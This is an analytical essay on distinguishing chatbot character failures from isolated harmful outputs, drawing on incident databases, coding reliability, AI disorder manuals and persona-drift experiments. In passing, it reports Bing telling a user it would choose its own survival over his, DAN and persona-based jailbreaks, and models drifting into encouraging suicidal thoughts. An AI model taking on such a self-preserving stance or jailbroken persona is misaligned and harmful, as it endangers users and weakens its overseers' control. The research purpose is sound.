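# Telling a chatbot character failure from an isolated harmful output

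## The distinction and the four candidate markers

A chatbot is a program that answers people's messages in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, which a company first trains to predict text and then trains to answer as one particular character, a helpful and polite assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes this character as a default. The model can produce many others, and the later training steers it toward this one but ties it there only loosely. The default persona is the assistant character that the provider trained or instructed the system to present, often with a name, a tone and a job.

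Chatbots sometimes send messages that insult users, threaten them or encourage them to hurt themselves. In some episodes, the chatbot gives one harmful answer and then returns to normal. In others, it sends many insults and keeps up the quarrel, perhaps under a new name, until it seems like a different character. Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Tencent's Yuanbao have both sent users hostile messages that raise the question of which kind of episode occurred. The same hostile sentence can appear in either kind, so anyone labelling an episode must look at what surrounds the sentence.

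A turn is one message by the user or the chatbot, and a conversation is a series of turns in one thread. As a working definition, a character failure is a stretch of chatbot output that maintains a stance or identity that conflicts with the one the provider assigned. An isolated harmful output is a harmful message that is not part of such a stretch. Both definitions apply only to text, whether or not the chatbot has an inner self.

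A harmful output is "isolated" here if it occurs without a departure from the chatbot's character, so a chatbot can send many isolated harmful outputs in a row. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. In one, a fourteen-year-old formed a relationship over several months with a companion chatbot that played a persona, and died by suicide. They point out that such an interaction can end in harm even if no single turn crosses a safety threshold. Their account does not describe the chatbot leaving its assigned persona, so the case would not count as a character failure, despite its length and gravity.

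A character failure does not have to be hostile either. In February 2026, a personal assistant agent named Paul, running on the model Claude Opus 4.5, answered an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. It also said it could not reach its user on Discord, the chat service they were using at that moment. The user contradicted it, and the next reply sounded like Paul again. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) reconstructed the episode from a backup. The reconstruction suggests that it was probably more than the one-message slip it appears to be.

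### What depends on the label

The distinction affects how many faults someone counts. If a chatbot insults one user twelve times in an evening, that is twelve faults to someone who treats the insults as isolated outputs, but one to someone who sees a character failure.

Public databases of AI harms distinguish incident reports from incident records. A report is a source document, usually a news article, about an event. A record is the short account that a database writes from its reports. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to attach a later article about the same event to the existing record, so ten articles about one conversation should still yield one incident. The database does not treat a chatbot's reply as an incident merely because it is false or offensive. Atherton and McGregor ask for a description of about 500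 characters, which leaves little room for a conversation.

A coder is a person or model that labels reports or transcripts according to written rules, which together are called a codebook. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, for example, already uses a language model to rate each incident in the AI Incident Database for 13 categories of harm, based on the raw reports.

The label also affects which fix a developer chooses. For a single bad answer, the obvious remedy is a filter that checks each message, or further training on that type of request. Such filters are poorly suited to problems that build up over a conversation. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten moderation systems on documented chatbot failures and concluded that most either could not process conversations or struggled when the problem lay in the sequence of messages.

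Repairs aimed at the persona can restrain the model's internal activity or fix the software around it. Lu and colleagues found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how far it is operating as the default assistant, and they kept activity along that direction within its normal range. In one test conversation with a simulated user in distress, the unrestrained model drifted away from the assistant persona over many turns and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. The restraint mitigated this. In Paul's case, the fault was in ordinary software, which sent the persona instructions when it opened a session but not when it resumed one. A message filter would have had nothing to block, but putting the instructions back restored Paul in ten of ten test sessions.

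However, the label only suggests a cause. Fraile Navarro first blamed the string of automated "heartbeat" checks that had filled the conversation before the lapse. That explanation fitted the transcript well, but it was wrong, because replaying the same conversation with the persona instructions in place produced no failure. A coder who has only a news article will probably be worse at identifying causes, so a codebook is more reliable if it covers only what the chatbot wrote.

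### The four markers and the text they need

A marker is an observable feature of the text that counts as evidence for a character failure. Four are candidates here.

| Marker | One-line test | Least text that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent stance | Does the chatbot keep up a hostile or bizarre stance over several of its turns in one conversation? | Several chatbot turns, with the user's turns between them |
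| Identity claim | Does it state that it is someone or something other than its assigned persona? | One message, plus knowledge of the assigned persona |
| Alternate name | Does it use as its own a name that the provider did not give it? | One message, plus the assigned name |
| Coherent hostility toward the user | Do its hostile remarks express one connected attitude to this user, such as a single grievance or accusation? | One long message at the least, usually several turns |

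*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), a framework for judging whether an AI system keeps a stable identity, distinguishes a change of stance from changes of style and role. An assistant that goes from formal prose to emoji has changed its style, while one that starts as an explainer and slides into giving prescriptions has changed its role. Neither change meets the test in the first row unless it comes with hostility or strangeness.

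Persona drift is an even broader notion. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) defines it as a gradual move away from the personality the provider specified, which can stay mild. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of drift in long coding sessions, tested 23 leading models and found substantial drift in some of them. The drift was concentrated in tone and in answers about identity, while plain factual answers hardly changed. If coders labelled every drift a character failure, they would include a lot of harmless text.

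A coder has to judge an identity claim against the assigned persona, because a true claim can still depart from it. Lu and colleagues observed that models told to act as a lawyer typically did so while still describing themselves as language models, so they took on a new role without changing identity. The reverse happened in the Paul replications, where the agent often announced that it was Claude. This was accurate about the underlying model but departed from the identity its operator had assigned.

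A name is the easiest marker to spot and also the easiest to misread, since users give chatbots nicknames and ask for role-play. The markers in the first and last rows overlap. A chatbot that pursues one grievance against a user for twenty turns meets both on the same evidence, so they should not count as independent confirmation. A chatbot can meet only one of these markers when it is bizarre at length without being hostile, or when it pursues a whole grievance in one long message.

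The markers a coder can use therefore depend on how much text survives. Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed over 700 incidents and kept 68 problematic conversations for their collection, including a case only if the exchange, or a significant portion of it, was public. (They also applied other criteria, so the ratio does not measure how often transcripts survive.) Even some of those 68 are very short. An entry for Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016, consists of one question and one reply in which Tay denied the Holocaust. A coder can check that reply for a new name or an identity claim but cannot tell from it whether the stance lasted. The right code for persistence is therefore "not determinable" rather than "absent", which would mean that the stance did not last.

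### Persistence and recurrence

A behaviour persists when it continues within one conversation, and recurs when it appears across many conversations, usually with different users. If a faulty template sends the same insult once to each of five hundred people, the insult recurs without persisting. A chatbot that argues with one person for forty turns, and with nobody else, shows persistent behaviour that does not recur. A user who comes back the next day in a fresh thread has started a new conversation under the definition above.

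Recurrence across conversations suggests a systematic cause, which a developer would want to know about, but even five hundred copies of one sentence are not evidence of a sustained character. News articles make recurrence easy to confuse with persistence within one conversation, because a reporter may print screenshots from five users in a row, and a hurried coder can read them as five turns of one exchange.

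Incident databases handle recurrence unevenly. The AI Incident Database has a category for it, the "variant", which is a distinct incident involving the same system, with substantially similar causes and harms. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list as unresolved whether repeat occurrences of a failure should count as one incident or many, and even when a single incident begins and ends. Databases may miss persistence altogether. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), a study of 499 incidents, warns that its source databases define an incident as a single event, so harm that accumulates over time is unlikely to appear in them. A conversation that gradually went wrong over several weeks, for example, may never be recorded.

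### Reliability and validity

Coding can fail on reliability, which is how consistently independent coders give the same label to the same material, or on validity, which is how well the label identifies what it is meant to. For example, two coders who labeled every message containing a swear word a character failure would agree almost perfectly, but their labels would be invalid because they would track swearing rather than character failure.

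The Paul experiments contain a less artificial example. In 18 replayed conversations, the user's correction seemed to have worked and the agent was chatting normally again. Fraile Navarro then had the user ask who was speaking. One of the 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 in sessions that had kept the persona instructions throughout. (These figures use a scoring scheme revised after coders disagreed; the scheme fixed in advance gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.) Coders who read only the normal-looking turns could all have agreed that the assigned identity was back, and they would have been wrong about nearly all of those conversations.

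The plainest measure of reliability is the share of cases on which two coders agree, but coders who label at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this, as *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of factors in cybersecurity incident response, notes in recommending it over simple percentages. The formula is

kappa = (Po - Pe) / (1 - Pe)

where Po is the observed share of agreement and Pe is the share that chance would give. To get Pe, multiply the two coders' shares for each label and add up the products, as *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026) did for two people coding 100 videos.

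Suppose two coders read 100 incident reports and record whether the chatbot used an alternate name in each. Both say yes on 20 reports and both say no on 60. Only the first says yes on 10, and only the second says yes on the other 10. They agree on 80 of the 100 reports, so observed agreement (Po) is 0.80. Each coder says yes 30 times and no 70 times, so the agreement expected by chance (Pe) is (0.30 × 0.30) + (0.70 × 0.70) = 0.58. Kappa is then 0.22 / 0.42, or 0.52, which means that 80 percent agreement is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement here.

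A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. Only conventions guide the interpretation of values between 0 and 1. Jiao and colleagues call a kappa of 0.58 moderate. They also cite a customary rule for a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, that firm conclusions need a value above 0.80 and that values between 0.67 and 0.80 support tentative ones.

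The uncertainty around a kappa value matters as much as the value itself. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of security risks with a ranking drawn from incidents and found a weighted kappa of 0.20, with a 90 percent interval from -0.16 to 0.57. The interval includes zero, so the agreement may be no better than chance. For the worked example, the usual approximation gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.71, which is wide for a hundred reports.

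Rare labels can lower kappa even when raw agreement is high. If the coders in the example instead both say yes on 2 reports, both say no on 88, and disagree on the other 10, with each saying yes to five, raw agreement rises to 90 percent but kappa falls to about 0.23. This is because two people who nearly always say no will nearly always agree by chance. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), which coded identity claims in posts by AI agents, had this problem. Strong claims made up 5.7 percent of its material, so a random sample of a hundred posts would have held about six. The study instead used a sample in which half the posts made strong claims, so its kappa does not describe the material as a whole. Anyone who tests the four markers on incident reports will probably face the same trade-off.

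### Whether existing codebooks use the markers

None of six published schemes for coding AI incidents appears to use the four markers together. The RealHarm taxonomy comes closest. One of its ten hazard categories, "Unsettling interaction", covers overly emotional, erratic, aggressive or excessively personal replies that leave the user uneasy. The category doesn't require persistence, a name or an identity claim, so a single outburst would get the same label as a forty-turn feud.

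*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* sorts failures into 14 modes. The closest to a character failure is "Failure to comply with contextual norms", in which a system does not meet user expectations, for instance by producing gibberish. Jiao and colleagues have a failure mode for overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design, but it concerns how the product draws people in, which a chatbot can do while staying in character.

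Two of the remaining schemes, MIT's tracker and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) framework, sort by harm, but a single bad answer can hurt someone in the same way as a sustained change of persona. According to AI Incident Database pages on the CSET framework, it requires an entity that experienced harm directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system, and two annotators classify each incident independently.

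The sixth scheme, GMF (goals, methods and failures), covers the technical causes of incidents. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the labels annotators have applied most often to known failures are "Generalization Failure" and "Unsafe Exposure or Access", and none of the most-used labels refers to a persona. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) note in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* that outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an incident. Annotators therefore mark each label as "known" or "potential" and tie it to the passage in the report that supports it, a practice worth borrowing.

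## What existing definitions and theories count as a disturbed character

Incident codebooks mostly sort events by harm or technical cause. Two recent manuals instead sort AI misbehaviour roughly as psychiatrists sort disorders, and both have entries on persona and identity. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025) describes 32 "dysfunctions" of AI systems. *Medicine for artificial intelligence* (Kato, Komura and colleagues, 2025) presents the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of AI Disorders version 1 (DSA-1), which lists 45 disorders in nine chapters.

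Watson and Hessami use psychiatric terms only as an analogy to describe behaviour, and make no claim about inner states. Kato and colleagues, however, hold that AI systems can have diseases. A coder can look at what each entry requires without settling that dispute.

### What the manuals require

Watson and Hessami define a "synthetic pathology" as a persistent, maladaptive pattern of deviation from intended operation that significantly impairs the system and goes beyond isolated errors or simple bugs. This is close to the distinction between a character failure and an isolated harmful output. However, they apply the persistence requirement unevenly across their 32 entries. Of the seven that concern how a system presents itself, only Mirror Tulpagenesis is listed as "persistent" in their table of characteristics. Fractured Self-Simulation is listed as "state-dependent" and Personality Inversion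 as "triggerable".

The first four rows below follow the symptom summaries in their article (a supplement has the detailed criteria). The last two rows come from DSA-1.

| Entry | What it covers | Must it last? | New name? | Hostility? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractured Self-Simulation | Inconsistent self-presentation across sessions or contexts | No | No | No |
| Personality Inversion | A mischievous, contrarian or "evil twin" persona that emerges suddenly or is easy to elicit | No | No | Mischief or contrariness is enough |
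| Hallucination of Origin | An invented life story | No | No | No |
| Mirror Tulpagenesis | Imagined companions based on users or other personas | Yes | No | No |
| Inconsistent Persona Disorder | Failure to keep a consistent identity, tone or factual self-reference | No minimum | No | No |
| Self-Awareness Delusion Disorder | Claims to be human or conscious | No | No | No |

Personality Inversion comes closest to a hostile character failure, but the term might also cover a single answer obtained with a trick prompt. The standard example is "DAN" (Do Anything Now), a prompt that turns ChatGPT into an alter ego that swears and breaks its provider's rules.

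The entries also overlap. Watson and Hessami illustrate eight different disorders with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, citing the same *New York Times* article for three of them. They classify "Venom", a malicious persona that Bing produced under adversarial prompting, as Mirror Tulpagenesis, although Personality Inversion seems to fit at least as well. They acknowledge that the mapping is interpretive and that disorders will often occur together. Even so, coders choosing among eight labels for one chatbot's behaviour have many ways to disagree.

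A small pilot tested whether raters agreed on diagnoses. Twelve colleagues, three of them self-described experts, read 20 short descriptions of incidents and picked the best of three diagnoses for each. On average, a rater chose the group's most common answer 83.8 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa for one pair of experts was 0.70.

These figures probably overstate how well the categories work. Each rater's own vote counts toward the most common answer, so twelve people choosing at random among three options would still match it about 48 percent of the time. Some descriptions also nearly stated the answer. One ended with Bing "showing a fragmented sense of self", and the options included Fractured Self-Simulation, defined as "Inconsistent or fragmented sense of identity".

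A bigger problem is that the raters couldn't answer "none of these". One description concerned Knight Capital, a firm that lost 440 million dollars in 2012 through faulty trading code. That looks like the kind of simple bug that the definition excludes, but the raters still had to choose a disorder for it. The pilot tested whether people could tell the disorders apart, but not whether they could tell a disorder from an isolated error.

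The relevant entry in DSA-1 is Inconsistent Persona Disorder, in the Medicine for Artificial Intelligence (MAI) Project's *Chapter F*. To diagnose it, a tester gives the system a persona and holds a conversation of several turns. The system has the disorder if it drops the persona easily, even unprompted by the user, or if it calls itself a language model and then a human in the same session. The entry sets no minimum number of turns and does not mention new names or hostility. The listed symptoms include abrupt switches between formal language and slang, which are only changes of style.

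A consistency test would miss some hostile chatbots. One that was hostile to a user in its first reply and stayed hostile for forty turns would pass, because its behavior was consistent. A coder would see the failure only by comparing the text with the persona the provider assigned. The entry's evaluation method allows for this, since a second person reads the log and judges whether the system kept to its persona.

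DSA-1 lists claims to be human or conscious as a separate disorder (MAI Project, *Chapter H*) and harmful content as another (MAI Project, *Full Classification Overview*). A hostile conversation that included a false identity claim could therefore receive three diagnoses. The MAI Project's *Glossary of Terms* defines a "syndrome" as a recurrent pattern of several abnormalities, but no syndrome in the manual includes all three.

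A disorder does not have to last, either. The MAI Project's *Case Studies* page diagnoses Hallucination Disorder from a single ChatGPT answer, which falsely stated that a user had murdered two of his children. It gives the case the highest severity grade because DSA-1 grades severity by harm to people.

Kato and colleagues acknowledge that their manual, *DSA-1* (Kato, 2025), is provisional. ChatGPT-4o drafted the first cases and classifications, people then revised them by hand, and no panel of experts has agreed on the result. Kato and colleagues leave testing whether raters agree to future work, and propose using expert panels, shared cases and Cohen's kappa. They also acknowledge that some entries do not fully separate symptoms from diagnostic criteria. The persona entry, for example, lists contradictory statements about the self under both headings.

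### Character as a tendency

In ordinary speech, a person's character is a tendency to act in certain ways. Someone who snaps at a colleague once may just be tired, but someone who does it every day is probably bad-tempered. DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, similarly defines a personality disorder as an "enduring pattern" of inner experience and behaviour that departs markedly from what the person's culture expects. The criteria, as reproduced in Mindsplain's *Personality Disorders DSM 5* (2019), also require the pattern to appear in at least two areas, such as thinking and emotional response. If character is a tendency, one hostile message is weak evidence of a hostile character, and repeated hostility is stronger evidence.

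Several hostile replies in a row can be much stronger evidence of a hostile character than a single one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one conversation in a thousand has tipped into a hostile character, and that half of the chatbot's replies in such a conversation are hostile. In other conversations, one reply in a hundred is hostile. After one hostile reply, the chance that the conversation has tipped is only about 5 percent. After two in a row it is about 71 percent, and after three about 99 percent.

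This calculation treats replies as independent once the type of conversation is fixed, but real replies are not. A user who keeps asking for insults will get several in a row from a chatbot that is merely complying. Repetition is good evidence only when the user's messages do not explain it, so a coder needs to see both sides of the conversation.

One objection is that a single message can express a whole attitude. In early 2023, Bing's chatbot reportedly told a user, Marvin von Hagen, that it would probably choose its own survival over his because of its duty to Bing's users. It also said it hoped the two of them could coexist peacefully. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) quotes these remarks as an example of language that suggests a self-aware entity. The remarks contain a ranking of priorities, a justification and a hope.

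The objection works for the content of an attitude but not for its duration. A language model generates a message one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A message that opens as a threat is likely to continue as one, so its sentences are not separate observations. A long and well-reasoned threat shows that the system produced one coherent hostile text, but the next reply might still have been friendly.

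Someone with access to the system could test whether a hostile message was an isolated output. Shanahan and colleagues suggest regenerating an answer many times from the same point in a conversation to see whether a falsehood is made up on the spot, in which case its meaning will vary a lot, or encoded in the model, in which case it will not. The method should also work for hostility. If 19 of 20 new replies are friendly, hostility was rare at that point in the conversation. If nearly all are hostile, hostility was the tendency there, even if the user saw only one hostile message. A coder who has only a news article cannot run this test, so the best substitute is to look for repetition within the conversation.

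### If every answer is some character's

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot is always playing a character, not only when it goes wrong. A language model continues text. To turn one into a chatbot, a developer starts the conversation with a hidden prompt that introduces a helpful assistant and usually includes some sample dialogue. The most plausible continuation is what such an assistant would write next, so the model plays that part.

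Each new message becomes part of the script. The opening description is short, and a long conversation can extend or overwrite it, so a user can unintentionally lead the chatbot to play a quite different part. The parts come from the training text, which contains many rejected lovers and many computers that attack people to protect themselves.

A model may need very little text to work out whose part to play. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes giving 143 words of a recent article to Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model, in its base version (the raw model, before any training as an assistant). It identified the journalist who wrote them, although the article was newer than the model. (Its attempt to continue the article in his style was poor.)

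On the role-play account too, the model starts a conversation without settling on one character. Many characters are compatible with the opening text, and each reply narrows the range. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot agrees to think of an object but never fixes on one, and only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. The narrowing would explain why hostility might persist, since one hostile reply makes the polite characters a worse fit for the text so far.

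For Shanahan and colleagues, it also follows that the model has no true voice underneath, and "it is role-play all the way down". They take a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a chatbot's restrictions, to show only that the model can play disagreeable characters, though people sometimes read it as exposing what the system is really like.

Their paper is about base models, and they say it is unclear how well the metaphor applies after the further training that commercial chatbots receive. That is a serious limitation, because nearly everyone in incident reports was using a chatbot with such training. Lu and colleagues later found that this training ties a model only loosely to its assistant persona, which suggests that a good part of the account still applies.

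If the polite assistant is itself a character, then a character failure must occur when the chatbot plays a part that its provider did not assign. Departure from the default persona is therefore a better criterion than the presence of a character. It is also easier to apply, because a coder can compare the text with an expected persona without guessing what produced the text.

One difficulty with departure is role-play that the user asked for. A comment on *how ai manipulates a case study*, a LessWrong post, interprets a strange ChatGPT persona as requested role-play. The user had asked for a character, and ChatGPT was reluctant at first, then invented more details as the user encouraged it. A coder who saw only the later messages might have labelled them a character failure. But a request cannot excuse everything, since DAN is also a requested role and its purpose is to break the provider's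 rules. It seems best to record the departure and the request separately.

Providers can also change the default. One of Watson and Hessami's pilot descriptions concerns Grok, xAI's chatbot, which praised Hitler in July 2025 after the company had loosened its filters to encourage less politically correct answers. Outsiders may not know what persona xAI had assigned, so they may be unable to judge how far those posts departed from it.

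### Whether the category adds anything

A sceptic could accept the role-play account and still see no use for a category of character failures. Messages harm people, and a list of harmful messages with their dates and severity already records that harm. Shanahan and colleagues note that a user tricked into sending real money will get little comfort from learning that the chatbot was only playing a role. This supports the sceptic's argument, because the user loses the same money whether or not the messages form a character.

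The label may also overstate the evidence. *Computational Dysfunction*, a preprint that likens the failures of language models to clinical psychopathy, calls manipulation and deception by these models "systematic, architecture driven disorders" rather than mere engineering bugs. Harmful text alone cannot establish such a disorder. The Common Reader's *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on number sequences that often included numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The model later gave malicious advice and praised extremist ideas. The essay raises the question of whether the model had developed an antisocial persona or only an internal rule about producing hostile responses. Either could produce the same words, so a sceptic can reasonably ask why anyone should prefer the persona explanation.

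The term "character failure" is best defended as a name only for a pattern in text, which a plain list of harmful messages would miss. Twelve insults look the same on such a list whether twelve users received one each or one user received them all. The list would also omit messages that may connect the insults in a single conversation, such as a new name, a complaint that the user had lied, or a refusal to return to the task, because most of these are harmless by themselves. Someone who adds these messages and notes which conversation every message on the list came from is already describing the pattern.

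That description does not assume an inner self. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the model explicitly represents the characters it plays. A real self would require much more. Rousse argues in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness* that reflective self-consciousness involves a unified standpoint from which a subject forms commitments, evaluates them and revises them in light of reasons. A grudge that runs through a transcript does not establish that the model has such a standpoint.

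For the same reason, coders cannot simply borrow the criteria for human patients. The alternative model of personality disorders in DSM-5 describes identity as the experience of oneself as unique, with clear boundaries between self and others, and coders cannot observe an experience in a transcript.

Even if the description is accurate, the category is useful only if the pattern helps predict something that a count of harmful messages does not, such as whether the next reply will be hostile or whether starting a new session will end the problem. Only experiments can show whether it does.

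### The case for and against each marker

A marker is necessary if no character failure can occur without it, and sufficient if its presence alone establishes a character failure. A marker that is neither is supporting evidence.

A character failure must, by definition, persist to some degree. It need not involve a hostile or bizarre stance, since a chatbot could calmly present itself as somebody else for an hour. But a persistent hostile or bizarre stance comes closest of the four markers to being sufficient. If an assistant that should be polite is hostile for forty turns to a user who did not ask for hostility, that is a character failure on any reading of the definition.

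Coders have to check that what persists is a stance. In another of Watson and Hessami's pilot descriptions, GPT-4o began to put nearly every verb in italics. When users corrected it, it apologised and used even more italics. The behaviour was bizarre and persistent, but it was a formatting loop rather than a stance.

A chatbot doesn't have to make a false claim about its identity to count as a disturbed character either, because it can abuse a user at length under its own name. Making one such claim isn't enough to qualify. In 2022, Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 insisted that it grew up in Dayton, Ohio, and had a computer science degree, but its life story changed from session to session. On the role-play account, models make these claims easily because most of the characters who refer to themselves in the training text are human, so a model that continues text will sometimes say it has a hometown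 or a degree.

A chatbot's claim about its identity is stronger evidence if the chatbot repeats it over several turns or maintains it when the user objects. The conversation then meets the definition, even without hostility, if the claimed identity conflicts with the assigned one and the user did not ask for it. Contradictory claims, which DSA-1 treats as a sign of disorder, are evidence that the default persona has become unstable, but not that a particular new character has replaced it.

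An alternate name is the weakest marker on its own, and the best-known examples are hard to classify. Watson and Hessami describe Bing's chatbot as alternating between "Bing" and "Sydney", its internal codename. If so, the name Sydney came from the provider, and a strict coder would not count it as an alternate name. "Venom" came up under adversarial prompting, so the user contributed to it. A coder needs to know where a name came from to code this marker correctly, and that is often harder than noticing the name.

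However, a new name could make it easier for the model to return to the same character later. In the scripts that Shanahan and colleagues describe, each speaker's name is the cue for that speaker's next line, and a new name could act as a similar cue. The name would then be a reason to expect the character to persist, though not a substitute for its persistence.

A character failure need not involve coherent hostility toward the user, because some departures from a chatbot's usual character are friendly or merely odd. Coherent hostility is still better evidence of a character failure than scattered abuse, since unrelated errors are unlikely to produce one grievance that continues through several remarks. It can mislead coders, however, when a chatbot copies hostility from its users, because the chatbot's remarks may sound coherent only because theirs were. According to Watson and Hessami,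 Microsoft's Tay absorbed and amplified toxic messages from Twitter users.

Readers can also see coherence that isn't in the text. Shanahan and colleagues warn about the Eliza effect, in which people see human feelings in a program's output. A coder who expects a grudge may see one in two insults and a curt refusal. A codebook that requires the grievance to be explicit in the text would help.

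## What laboratory experiments show about lasting changes of persona

If the role-play account is right, a chatbot that has left its default persona should tend to remain out of it. Researchers can test this in a laboratory by rerunning a conversation, asking the same question at several points in it, and sometimes measuring the model's internal activity as it answers. They can't test it from an incident report, which describes a conversation that happened once. Most of the departures from the default persona that they have studied are odd, over-intimate or merely informal, and very few are hostile.

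### Measuring distance from the assistant

Before a language model produces a token, it converts the text so far into long lists of numbers called activations. Lu and colleagues used activations to measure how far a model has moved from its default persona. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, whose internal workings are open to inspection.

They instructed each model to play 275 characters, among them a consultant, a bard and a ghost. Each character answered 240 questions under five different instructions, which gave 1,200 answers. A second model filtered out the answers in which the character did not come through, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest. They also averaged the activations for the model's ordinary answers. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two results:

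axis = average activation as the assistant − average activation across the fully played characters

A reply's position on this axis is its projection, or how far its activations point in that direction. A high value means the reply is close to the default assistant, and a low value means it is closer to the other characters. Lu and colleagues also found that the direction along which the characters differed most from one another was similar to this axis, with reviewers and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other.

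Models tend to behave worse when they are further from the assistant persona, but the link is loose. In one test, the first message gave the model a character and an unrelated question, and the second asked for something harmful, such as advice on a ransomware attack. The further the first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounts for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation. The choice of character also mattered, as the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though the two were about equally far from the assistant persona.

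Holding the activations within the assistant's range cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on four tests of ability. This is better evidence that distance causes harm than a correlation is. Lu and colleagues picked the best of many settings using these same tests, so the figure is probably a little high. A reply counted as harmful if the model helped with a harmful request, even if it was friendly to the user.

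A coder cannot use the axis directly, because news articles don't include the model's activations. The axis is relevant to incident reports only if movement along it shows in the text.

### How long a departure lasts

Lu and colleagues tested whether models move along the axis during a conversation by having other AI models play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The model stayed within the assistant's range in coding and writing, but drifted much further from the assistant in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about AI. The pattern held for all three models and for three different simulated users. Real users may behave differently, and none of the three models was a leading one.

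Some departures were visible in the text. In one staged conversation, the user kept insisting to Qwen that something more than pattern matching was going on inside it. Qwen hedged at first, but after the user mentioned that relatives were worried, it replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." Its position on the axis stayed low. A coder could see from the transcript, without activations, that Qwen had taken a bizarre stance and kept it.

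However, the user's messages may have kept the model there. Lu and colleagues predicted each reply's position from the user message just before it. That message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on where it was before. In another conversation, Qwen began as a broker of insider information and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary how-to questions, it returned to the assistant's range and refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

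If a chatbot's persona depended only on the user's latest message, its persistence would reveal more about the user than about the chatbot. But that message is itself a product of the conversation so far, as Lu and colleagues point out. A fairer test would keep the message the same and vary only what came before it.

*ContextEcho* does this with 57 real work sessions, most of them programming. The researchers copied each session at several points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. They compared its answer with the one the model gave after meaningless filler of the same length. For example, a model that said it had no preference after filler might choose Python after hours of debugging. A judge model scored both answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). In the session used to compare models, 17 of 23 models scored at least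 0.30 lower after the real work than after the filler.

The change was present at the first measurement and declined only mildly afterwards. It also persisted through compaction, in which the software replaces a long history with a summary. Across 169 compactions, the average gap changed by only 0.03 points.

This is still weak evidence for a lasting character. Sessions from unrelated projects shifted the answers about as much, so the models were not carrying on a particular character formed in one conversation. All 23 models in the comparison read a transcript produced by a Claude model, which for most was another company's model. The size of the effect also depended on the judge. Across all sessions, five judge models disagreed even on whether the average answer had moved away from the assistant or toward it, although they agreed fairly well on which models drifted more. An extension in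 September 2026 found a large drift in Claude Opus 5 and almost none in GPT-6, so a result for one current model may not apply to another.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* tracked the text of conversations over 20 turns. Two models debated a controversial topic, one for and one against, and the researchers converted each reply into a vector that summarises its meaning. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies fell in a region separate from those of other models, whatever the topic. The models scored between 1.5 and 4.1 on the study's measure of separation, where a score above 1 means that the nearest other model's region is further away than the spread within the model's own. The pattern also appeared when the researchers dropped the for-and-against roles, and when they repeated some debates.

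A conversation can therefore settle into a style that does not depend on its subject. That style is not necessarily a departure from the model's default persona, because a model that ends every debate sounding like itself may just be showing that persona more clearly. The study also recounts a case that Anthropic reported in 2025. In more than 90 percent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the exchange moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. The result was bizarre and lasting, and no human was there to encourage it, although the copies encouraged each other.

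The models' assigned opinions were less stable than their manner. When different models debated each other, Grok held a strong position throughout, while the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move toward neutral. Some GPT models told to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it. A stance that lasts 20 turns is informative because many do not, but it may still come from the other speaker. Models paired with Claude Haiku, for example, took up its habit of commenting on the conversation. Of the four markers, persistence has the most experimental support, but coders can rely on it only if they can read both sides of the conversation.

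### Changes of identity that do not show

Fraile Navarro tested whether a lost identity comes back, using Paul, the agent whose persona instructions disappeared when its session resumed. Fraile Navarro supplied the instructions either on every turn or only at the start of the session. The agent received 1, 3, 7 or 15 automated checks before a human greeted it. A session counted as a failure if the agent answered the human with the code meant for automated checks, did not recognise the chat channel, or spoke of Paul as somebody else. Of the 40 sessions with instructions only at the start, 37 failed, compared with none of the 20 with instructions on every turn.

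A single automated check produced a failure in all ten sessions, and fifteen checks made failure no more likely. The change was therefore abrupt rather than gradual, and a codebook that required gradual drift would miss it. The agent could also keep the Paul persona after its instructions were gone. When a human exchange rich in Paul's personality replaced the automated checks, the agent never treated Paul as someone else in 20 sessions.

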